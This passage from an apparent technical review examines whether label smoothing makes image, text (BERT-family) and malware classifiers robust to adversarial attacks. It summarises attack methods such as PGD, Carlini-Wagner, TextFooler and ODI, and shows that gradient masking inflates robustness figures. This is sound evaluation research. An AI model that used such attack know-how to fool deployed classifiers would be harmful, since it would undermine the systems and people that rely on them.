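| BIM, MNIST LeNet | 94.6 | 94.6 / 94.2 / 94.2 | 94.7 / 94.6 / 94.5 | 94.6 / 94.4 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 94.5 / 91.4 | 97.4 |
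| BIM, CIFAR-10 LeNet | 1.5 | 9.3 / 13.1 / 10.0 | 6.4 / 14.0 / 0.0 | 6.2 / 14.0 / 10.3 | 7.4 / 11.4 / 9.0 | 16.8 |
| BIM, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0.3 | 13.5 / 14.2 / 23.0 | 10.2 / 16.7 / 24.8 | 15.3 / 14.2 / 26.5 | 5.4 / 2.1 / 4.5 | |
| BIM, SVHN LeNet | 11.7 | 37.1 / 42.1 / 32.2 | 40.3 / 40.8 / 47.0 | 43.5 / 39.3 / 26.6 | 42.3 / 26.5 / 20.0 | 41.9 |

Smoothing raised robust accuracy most on SVHN and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. It barely helped on MNIST with LeNet at this budget. Adversarial training did better than every smoothed model on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, but adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4 did better than adversarial training on SVHN.

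For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, Goibert and Dohmatob give no budget, so the following figures are not comparable with the ones above.

| Attack and model | Hard targets | Standard | Adversarial | Boltzmann | Second-best | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, MNIST linear | 2.5 | 3.6 / 8.0 / 68.3 | 3.7 / 9.2 / 34.1 | 3.3 / 8.8 / 41.4 | 3.5 / 15.2 / 51.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepFool, MNIST LeNet | 5.0 | 3.5 / 18.3 / 38.0 | 4.7 / 29.9 / 52.9 | 3.1 / 31.4 / 50.0 | 2.8 / 14.2 / 30.5 | 57.1 |
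| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 LeNet | 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 3.6 | 7.3 / 4.9 / 5.7 | 4.0 / 3.0 / 33.0 | 5.1 / 5.9 / 3.2 | 5.0 / 3.7 / 6.4 | |
| DeepFool, SVHN LeNet | 3.1 | 2.0 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.0 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 1.4 / 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST linear | 1.5 | 1.3 / 2.5 / 3.1 | 1.4 / 5.6 / 7.3 | 1.4 / 3.5 / 5.9 | 1.7 / 7.1 / 0.7 | 10.8 |
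| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST LeNet | 2.6 | 2.2 / 4.6 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 4.2 / 8.4 | 1.8 / 4.6 / 6.2 | 1.6 / 12.8 / 47.4 | 44.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 LeNet | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 1.5 | 2.9 / 8.7 / 15.9 | 2.2 / 9.8 / 20.5 | 1.9 / 8.9 / 23.1 | 6.3 / 17.3 / 10.6 | |
| Carlini-Wagner, SVHN LeNet | 3.1 | 0.6 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 1.0 / 3.9 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 4.5 | 0.9 / 6.2 / 5.2 | 0.0 |

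The 33.0 for adversarial smoothing on the CIFAR-10 ResNet is far from its neighbours and may be a misprint for 3.3.

Goibert and Dohmatob conclude that label smoothing always makes a model more robust than hard targets do. They recommend adversarial or Boltzmann smoothing as the default, but add that the schemes produced no major differences overall. Their tables support the lack of major differences better than the claim that smoothing always helps. Under DeepFool, most of the smoothed SVHN models and, at α = 0.005, all four smoothed MNIST LeNets did worse than their hard-target counterparts.

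At α = 0.1, adversarial smoothing had higher robust accuracy than standard smoothing in 13 of the 20 rows. Its average advantage was 1.2 points, half of which came from one row, DeepFool on the MNIST LeNet. One would expect a small difference, since both schemes have the same best output.

The tables also give only one figure per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. Comparing adversarial and Boltzmann smoothing gives some idea of this variation. If the Boltzmann results used the suggested temperature of 0.001, the two schemes were almost the same method. Yet at α = 0.4 on SVHN, their robust accuracies under BIM were 47.0% and 26.6%. If nearly identical methods can differ by 20 points, a difference of one or two points between schemes is weak evidence that one is better.

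Second-best smoothing differed from the other schemes. It was the weakest against BIM on the CIFAR-10 ResNet at every α, but at α = 0.1 it was the best against Carlini-Wagner in four of the five settings. Its strongest result, 47.4% on the MNIST LeNet at α = 0.4, is slightly better than that of adversarial training. However, at the same α it left the MNIST linear model at 0.7%, worse than with hard targets, so the LeNet result can't be relied on.

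Without an attack, smoothing usually had little effect on accuracy. At α = 0.1, standard smoothing raised it from 88.6% to 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 88.4% to 89.4% on SVHN. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 50.5% on the CIFAR-10 LeNet and from 88.4% to 83.1% on SVHN. Strong smoothing could also lower accuracy. With adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4, the CIFAR-10 LeNet reached 14.8%, barely above guessing. Second-best smoothing at the same strength lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.8 points across the five settings.

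### Reasons to distrust the largest gains

Goibert and Dohmatob write in a footnote that they used too few iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN LeNet, and that more iterations would have broken the models. The ResNet's 23.1% under Boltzmann smoothing therefore results from the short attack. On the CIFAR-10 LeNet, which the footnote does not mention, no scheme got above 1.4%.

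The results at larger budgets are odd too. The table shows the robust accuracy of the MNIST LeNet under BIM, in percent.

| Training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 94.6 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard, α = 0.005 | 94.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Standard, α = 0.1 | 94.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Standard, α = 0.4 | 94.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 |
| PGD-trained | 97.4 | 94.0 | 49.8 |

Moving half a percent of the probability appears to raise robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 from 0% to 81.5%, well above adversarial training. Doubling the largest change the attacker can make, from 0.2 to 0.4, barely affects this model. More smoothing makes the network look less robust under this attack but more robust under Carlini-Wagner.

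In some settings, BIM lowered accuracy less than the one-step FGSM. On SVHN with Boltzmann smoothing at α = 0.005 and ε = 0.2, accuracy was 35.2% under FGSM and 42.4% under BIM. An effective iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step one. These patterns suggest that smoothing interfered with the gradients the attacks follow, and *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion after trying stronger attacks.

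The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven at larger budgets. On SVHN at ε = 0.2, the adversarially trained model scored 7.1% under FGSM, against 38.1% for adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4. But the adversarially trained model had trained with only three PGD steps and against changes of at most 0.05, a quarter of the test budget.

Another result makes it harder to attribute the robustness to smaller logit gaps. Struppek and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks trained with positive and with negative label smoothing. Positive smoothing could make the networks more robust, but negative smoothing reduced the success of untargeted attacks further in almost every case. Negative smoothing rewards wider logit gaps, while all the schemes above favor narrower ones on correctly classified examples. If both appear to help, either smaller gaps are an incomplete explanation or the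 attacks are an incomplete test of robustness.

These experiments give no good reason to replace standard smoothing with any of the other three schemes for image classifiers. Anyone trying adversarial smoothing should train several models with each scheme and compare each model's lowest accuracy under any attack at one fixed budget.

### Text classifiers

Attacks on text can't shift every input value slightly, so they usually replace words. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) tested whether smoothing helps against such attacks (*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*). They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, and two related models, DistilBERT and ALBERT, to classify text.

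Two of the attacks are black-box, meaning they query the model without seeing its weights. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with synonyms, while BAE uses another language model to suggest replacements. The other two, SemAttack and a gradient-based attack, are white-box and use the model's gradients to search for replacements.

The table gives the attack success rate on BERT, which is the percentage of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors, so lower is better. Hard targets are listed first and standard smoothing at α = 0.45 second. SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews labelled positive or negative, AG News contains news articles on four topics, and SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled with one of three relations.

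| Data | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 | 99.9 → 87.0 |
| AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 | 98.6 → 68.9 |
| SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 | 96.1 → 86.4 |

Smoothing lowered the attack success rate in all 16 cases and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text. Success rates fell further as α increased to about 0.45, with no improvement beyond that. At α = 0.45, the true class in these models has a target of 0.775 with two classes and 0.66 with four.

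The gains look smaller when measured by robust accuracy. Judged by SemAttack alone, smoothing appears to have raised robust accuracy on Yelp from 6% to 62%. But TextFooler still fooled the smoothed model on 92.9% of the texts it had classified correctly, so the model's robust accuracy was at most 7%. Smoothing reduced the success rates of the white-box attacks by 7 to 57 points and those of the black-box attacks by at most 12 points. An attacker with the weights could also run TextFooler, so the SemAttack results are weak evidence of how safe the model is.

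Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial smoothing on AG News and SNLI, where it did about as well as standard smoothing at α = 0.45. On AG News, for example, TextFooler succeeded 77.7% of the time against adversarial smoothing and 77.5% against standard smoothing. At α = 0.1, standard smoothing did better, with a success rate of 78.4% for the attack compared with 85.3% under adversarial smoothing. The comparison slightly understates the difference in strength, because their standard scheme returns part of α to the true class and the adversarial scheme does not.

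Smoothing did not help everywhere. With it, BAE's success rate against ALBERT on SST-2 rose from 60.2% to 65.0%. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on one set of film reviews and tested it on another, TextFooler and BAE succeeded as often against the smoothed model as against the unsmoothed one. Smoothing still helped in a transfer from SST-2 to Yelp, where SemAttack's success rate fell from 95.8% to 68.2%, but the drop was about half as large as when BERT was trained on Yelp.

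They count smoothed models' lower confidence in their errors as a further benefit. On SST-2, average confidence on TextFooler's successful examples fell from 78% to 64%. This is weak evidence of robustness, since smoothing lowers confidence on nearly all inputs. The altered texts provide slightly better evidence. Those that fooled the smoothed model on SST-2 were less similar to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.78 instead of 0.80, so TextFooler had to change the meaning a little more.

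### Malware detection

The evidence from malware detection concerns a different kind of q′. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) present an Android malware detector that won a competition on robust detection. The detector represents each app as about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission. The attacker can change 25, 50 or 100 of these features and see the detector's confidence after every attempt.

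With two classes, there is only one wrong class, but q′ can still vary from app to app. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues took q′ from the predictions of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. If the forest gives a malicious app a 70% probability of being malicious, then at α = 0.2 the app's target for the malicious class is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. Apps that the forest classifies with less certainty get softer labels. This resembles knowledge distillation from a simpler teacher.

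They trained the same small network in several ways and tested each version on 1,250 malicious apps. The table gives the number detected, calculated from the reported rates, and the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged.

| Training | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 943 | 191 | 142 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 967 | 257 | 180 | 72 | 0.5% |
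| Smoothing, α = 0.4 | 991 | 205 | 132 | 82 | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, up to 75 features | 1,017 | 392 | 216 | 125 | 1.1% |
| Adversarial training, up to 100 features | 1,053 | 471 | 220 | 120 | 1.6% |

Smoothing with α between 0.1 and 0.2 helped, while higher values reduced robustness. At α = 0.4, most of the improvement against 25 changes was gone, and against 50 changes the network did worse than with hard targets. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this to labels that depend too much on the forest's predictions and too little on the true class. The best α for text classifiers was much higher, but those experiments used a uniform q′, so the two results don't conflict.

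Part of the gain may also come from the smoothed networks flagging more apps of every kind. Both had more false alarms than the hard-target network, and a lower alarm threshold catches more malware with or without an attack. A fairer test would adjust each network's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate before attacking it. The same applies to the two adversarially trained networks, whose false-alarm rates exceeded the competition's limit of 1%.

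Adversarial training nonetheless had a much larger effect than smoothing. Against attacks with 25 changes, the hard-target network made 191 detections. Adversarial training added between 201 and 280 to that number, while smoothing at α = 0.2 added 66. The most robust network in the winning system used both, with α = 0.5. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose this α by searching for values that still improved robustness on top of adversarial training.

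## Why smaller logit gaps can look like robustness

### A cheap substitute for defensive distillation

Label smoothing entered research on adversarial examples as a less laborious replacement for defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) train one network, use its output probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same design, and deploy the second. Both networks train at a high softmax temperature, and the deployed one runs at a temperature of 1. In one experiment, defensive distillation cut the success rate of their attack from 95% to under 0.5%.

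In *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow (2016) skipped the first network and trained on ordinary smoothed labels. They found partial resistance to FGSM, the one-step attack. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might stop simple attacks like this but not the stronger iterative ones. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) later described the gain as "a small amount of robustness".

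Defensive distillation soon failed. A network that meets its targets at a temperature of 20 has logit gaps 20 times as wide as it would at a temperature of 1. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax output is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and its gradient nearly vanishes. Papernot and colleagues had measured gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. The softmax gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−gap), so widening the gap by 69 is enough to shrink it that much.

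Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits back down before computing the gradient and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. On handwritten digits, they could then make the network assign 96.4% of the images to a wrong class of their choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that FGSM also succeeded against distilled networks when the attacker built the examples on an undistilled substitute network. Distillation had caused gradient masking, meaning it made gradients useless to an attack without eliminating adversarial examples.

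Label smoothing makes the logits smaller. Whether this moves adversarial examples further from the original inputs depends on how it also affects the gradients.

### The smallest successful change

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived a simple estimate of how much an attacker has to change an image. Let m be the logit gap between the true class and some wrong class. Let g be the gradient of that gap with respect to the input, which is the true class's logit gradient minus the wrong class's. For a small change δ, the new gap is approximately

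m + gᵀδ

The attack succeeds when this falls below zero. As in the Gaussian example, the best attack within a budget ε moves every value against the sign of its weight, here its entry in g. This lowers the gap by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. The smallest successful budget is therefore

ε* = m / ‖g‖₁

and the attacker picks the wrong class for which this ratio is smallest.

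Suppose an image has three pixels, the bird logit leads the airplane logit by 0.5, and the gradient of that gap is g = (2, −3, 5). Then ‖g‖₁ is 10, and the attacker needs a budget ε* of 0.05. The change (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) lowers the gap by 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.5. Halving every logit reduces the gap to 0.25, but it also reduces g to (1, −1.5, 2.5), so the same change lowers the gap by 0.25 and the attacker still needs a budget of 0.05. Halving the gap without changing the gradient would reduce the required budget to 0.025, making the network easier to fool.

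Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate against FGSM. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, it predicted that 55.0% of the test images would survive, and 56.2% did. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, it predicted 56.7%, but 95.3% survived. The MNIST budget is 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and a linear approximation is less reliable over such large changes.

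### Rescaling the logits moves no boundary

For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, because g is the difference between two weight vectors and is the same at every input. Multiplying all the weights and intercepts by a constant multiplies both m and ‖g‖₁ by that constant, so the distance to the boundary doesn't change. In the linear classifiers that Beck and colleagues studied, raising α mainly changed the norm of the weights rather than their direction.

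Dividing all the logits of any network by 10 leaves the predicted class unchanged for every image, altered or not. Every adversarial example for the original network therefore still works against the rescaled one. Temperature scaling also divides the logits by a constant, so it can correct overconfidence but cannot improve true robustness.

Goibert and Dohmatob reach a different conclusion because their estimate leaves out the logit gap. They write that an attack succeeds once ε reaches 1/‖g‖₁, and infer that smoothing makes a network more robust by shrinking g. In the three-pixel example, their formula gives 0.1 before the halving and 0.2 after it, although the attacker needs 0.05 in both cases. The 1 in their formula may be the gap between probabilities, which is close to 1 in a confident network, but the gradients are those of the logits.

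Rescaling the logits can still change the result of an attack. FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which pushes the true class's logit down and each wrong class's logit up in proportion to that class's predicted probability. With logits of 5 for the true class and 2, 0 and −1 for the others, the strongest wrong class gets 84% of the upward push. If all the logits are divided by 5, it gets only 45%, and more of the attack's budget goes into raising classes that are further from overtaking the true class. The two networks have exactly the same adversarial examples, but the attack may find fewer of them on the rescaled network.

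Label smoothing can further dilute a cross-entropy attack's push towards any one wrong class, because it drives all the wrong-class logits towards the same value. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this problem by using only the gap to the strongest wrong class. Evaluators often run PGD on both losses, and the lower of the two accuracies is the better guide to robustness.

### How adversarial training improves the ratio

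Real robustness requires a larger ratio of gap to gradient. Shafahi and colleagues list three ways training can increase this ratio: widen the gap, shrink the gradients, or align the gradients of different logits so that an input change that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the others. A linear classifier can become more robust only by changing the direction of its weights, as when the Gaussian example's weights moved from (1, 1) to (4, 1).

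Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacked images are harder to classify, so less confident predictions minimize the cross-entropy. But the gradients shrink much more than the gap, and their alignment improves slightly, so the ratio rises.

This raised the possibility that shrinking the logits directly would shrink the gradients as well, without the cost of generating adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues tried two ways of doing it. One was label smoothing. The other was logit squeezing, which Kannan and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. It adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the ordinary loss:

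cross-entropy + β‖z‖

Here z contains the logits for a batch of images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Logit squeezing penalises the logits themselves, whereas label smoothing depends only on the differences between them.

Neither penalty worked alone. On MNIST, smoothing reduced ‖g‖₁, but it also shrank the logit gap so much that the estimated robustness fell slightly.

### Adding noise to the training images

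Shafahi and colleagues got different results when they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, changing every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. They argue that smoothing controls the logits only at the training images, while an attack moves to nearby points that the network never saw. Adding noise means the network trains on some of those nearby points too.

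The linear approximation shows why the combination could work. Noise changes the gap by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. To keep the noisy copies near the optimal gap, training has to make σ‖g‖₂ small compared with m. Uniform rescaling can't do this because it shrinks both by the same factor.

Random noise changes the logit gap much less than an attack of the same size per pixel. An attack lowers the gap by ε‖g‖₁, while noise with standard deviation σ typically changes it by about σ‖g‖₂. The norm ‖g‖₁ can be as large as ‖g‖₂ times the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that σ should be larger than the attack budget ε.

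The table gives their MNIST results in percent, for 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3. The transfer column uses PGD examples built on an ordinarily trained network.

| Training | σ | Updates | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.5 | 400,000 | 99.1 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 89.4 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0 | 400,000 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
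| Smoothing, α = 0.75 | 0 | 400,000 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 0 | 400,000 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.1 | 400,000 | 99.4 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 63.7 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.3 | 400,000 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 85.4 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 400,000 | 99.2 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 89.5 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 0.3 | 100,000 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 77.2 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 0.3 | 2,000,000 | 99.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
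| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0 | 400,000 | 64.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 400,000 | 99.2 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial training | | | 98.8 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 96.8 |

Without noise, label smoothing gave no robust accuracy at any strength tested. With noise of σ between 0.3 and 0.5 and at least 400,000 updates, robust accuracy was roughly 70% to 84%, well below what adversarial training achieves. Kannan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with logit squeezing, which reached 86.4% with noise, while noise alone reached about 25%.

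The size of the logit gap had little effect on robustness. At σ = 0.5 and 400,000 updates, raising the smoothing strength α from 0.2 to 0.95 reduces the optimal logit gap from 3.71 to 0.42, but the lower of the two PGD accuracies stayed between 73% and 79% across the four strengths tested. The amount of noise and the length of training had larger effects. If small gaps caused the robustness, the strongest smoothing should have produced much higher accuracy than the weakest.

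### Smoothing and squeezing on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Here σ is on the 0–255 pixel scale, and all figures except the update counts are percentages.

| Training | σ | Updates | No attack | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 30 | 80,000 | 91.1 | 71.9 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 67.5 |
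| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 30 | 320,000 | 90.2 | 74.7 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 67.6 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 20 | 160,000 | 92.9 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 71.6 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.7 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 20 | 160,000 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 70.8 |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 30 | 160,000 | 90.5 | 72.1 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 67.1 |
| Adversarial training | | 80,000 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 63.4 |

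These networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unaltered images, and more robust to FGSM and transfer attacks. They also took less computation. Each update of adversarial training includes seven attack steps, so its 80,000 updates require as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones, four times as many as most of the other runs used.

The advantage under PGD is less reliable. When the attack uses the cross-entropy loss, the smoothed network with α = 0.95 and σ = 30 appears to beat adversarial training, with 53.9% accuracy. When it uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, on the same images and at the same budget, accuracy falls 13 points to 40.7%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy differs by about one point between the two losses. Every smoothed network did worse than adversarial training when each network is judged by its lower accuracy, and only logit squeezing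 did better.

Logit squeezing lost its lead over adversarial training under a longer attack. Shafahi and colleagues again attacked the squeezed network with σ = 30, using the Carlini-Wagner loss and more steps. Its robust accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 45.3% at 40, 42.4% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They call the decline slight, but acknowledge that the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained one at this strength. Restarting the cross-entropy attack from nine random points lowered the accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%. However, Mosbach and colleagues concluded from their own tests that logit squeezing mostly makes adversarial examples harder to find.

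The CIFAR-10 results also can't show how much smoothing contributed, because every smoothed or squeezed network was trained with noise and no network was trained with noise alone for comparison. One result also looks faulty, because a network with α = 0.9 and σ = 30 scored 33.9% under 20-step PGD but 2.0% under FGSM, which should be the weaker attack, and about 10% under every transfer attack. Either the PGD attack failed badly on this network or there was a measurement error.

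On CIFAR-100, logit squeezing reached 30.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 26.0% under 200 steps. An adversarially trained network reached 17.1% and 16.5%, but it had trained against only two attack steps per update. Logit squeezing was only slightly faster, taking 28.8 hours compared with 34.3 for adversarial training.

### Smoothing on clean images alone

In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing, without noise or adversarial examples. The network seemed substantially robust, with 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, close to the 46.1% of an adversarially trained network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 8/255.

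In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, label smoothing at a strength equivalent to α = 0.83 reduced the range of the logits from about 20 under hard targets to about 1.2. The optimal-gap formula gives a gap of 1.10 at this strength. Summers and Dinneen suggested that such consistent logits might contribute to robustness, but by the rescaling argument, small logits alone are no reason to expect it.

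More attack steps removed most of the apparent robustness. The table shows accuracy in percent on three datasets, with a perturbation budget of 12/255 for SVHN. Blank cells mean no result was reported.

| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hard targets | 87.4 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
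| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 86.9 | 54.7 | 49.4 | 41.7 | 34.4 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 75.8 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-100, smoothing | 55.0 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 50.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | |
| SVHN, smoothing | 97.0 | 50.8 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 | |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 85.3 | 50.5 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 38.0 | |

Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.1 points and the smoothed network's by 27.2. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, ten steps were enough to defeat smoothing. Kannan and colleagues had also found little robustness on ImageNet, where a smoothed ResNet-101 was 1.6% accurate under PGD.

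Even very weak smoothing greatly increased accuracy under FGSM, from 6.1% at α = 0 to 38.3% at α = 0.011, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually with α. Summers and Dinneen could not explain the jump under FGSM. Small logits are an unlikely cause, since the optimal logit gap at α = 0.011 is still 6.8. Equal wrong-class logits are a more plausible cause, because even weak smoothing pulls them together and FGSM has only one step to find the right direction.

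Smoothing did better against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. The smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on ten-step adversarial examples built on an ordinary network, compared with 26.8% for a separately trained hard-target network. This suggests that smoothing changed the decision boundary as well as the gradients, since masked gradients alone can't protect a network from examples built on another network. The benefit was small on CIFAR-100, at 37.0% compared with 33.3%. An attacker who has the weights can also run the 1,000-step attack, so the smoothed CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 7.2%.

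### Small logits in adversarial logit pairing

The same question about scale arises for a defence that does use adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing, the main proposal of Kannan and colleagues, adds a penalty to adversarial training for the squared difference between an image's logits a and the logits b of its adversarial version. The idea is that both versions should get the same interpretation from the network. Summers and Dinneen argued that much of the benefit comes from smaller logits instead. Expanding the penalty gives

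‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2aᵀb + ‖b‖²

The first and last terms are logit-squeezing penalties, and only the middle term depends on how well the two sets of logits match. The network can also reduce the whole penalty by shrinking all the logits, without making the two sets any closer relative to their size. With logits of (5, 0) for the original image and (3, 1) for the altered one, the penalty is 5. Halving all the logits reduces it to 1.25.

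Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. Pairing reduced the variance of the logits on unaltered images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training gave slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to a network that already used pairing made it less robust.

The improvement may be partly an effect of the attack used to measure it. Under 20-step PGD, the network with pairing scored 48.5%, against 45.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from the network's outputs without computing gradients, the scores were 46.1% and 45.4%, but that test used only 1,000 images, too few to establish a difference of 0.7 points. Summers and Dinneen accept that pairing probably masks gradients to some extent, which even 1,000 steps of PGD did not reveal. They also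 note that later attacks with many more steps broke the defence on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues had reported a rise from 3.9% to 27.9%.

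## Testing whether the robustness is real

A high robust accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or that the attack failed to find them. To tell which, an evaluator can run a different attack on the same network with the same budget. If accuracy drops sharply, the first figure was high because the first attack was weak.

### One smoothed network under eight attacks

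Fu, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a WideResNet-34-10, a large residual network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing strength of α = 0.9, which keeps the network's logits within a range of about 0.8. They chose this strength because it gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, so they also selected for whatever defeats that attack.

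For comparison, they attacked two adversarially trained networks of the same design. One was trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget ε of 8/255.

| Attack | Restarts | Steps | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
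|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| FGSM | none | 1 | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD | none | 10 of size ε/5 | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD | none | 20 of size ε/10 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD | none | 40 of size ε/20 | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| PGD, margin loss | none | 20 of size ε/10 | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted | 18 | 20 of size ε/10 | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
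| APGD | 1 | 100, automatic size | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| ODI | 20 | 20 of size ε/10 | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss, compares the true class's logit only with the highest wrong-class logit. MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. APGD adjusts its own step size, and ODI (output diversified initialization) first moves the image to a point where the network's logits are very different, then attacks from there.

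The smoothed network appears to beat both adversarially trained networks by about 20 points or more under 20-step PGD, but it classifies roughly 15 images in 10,000 correctly under ODI. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy falls by only 2.1 and 2.5 points between 20-step PGD and their worst result.

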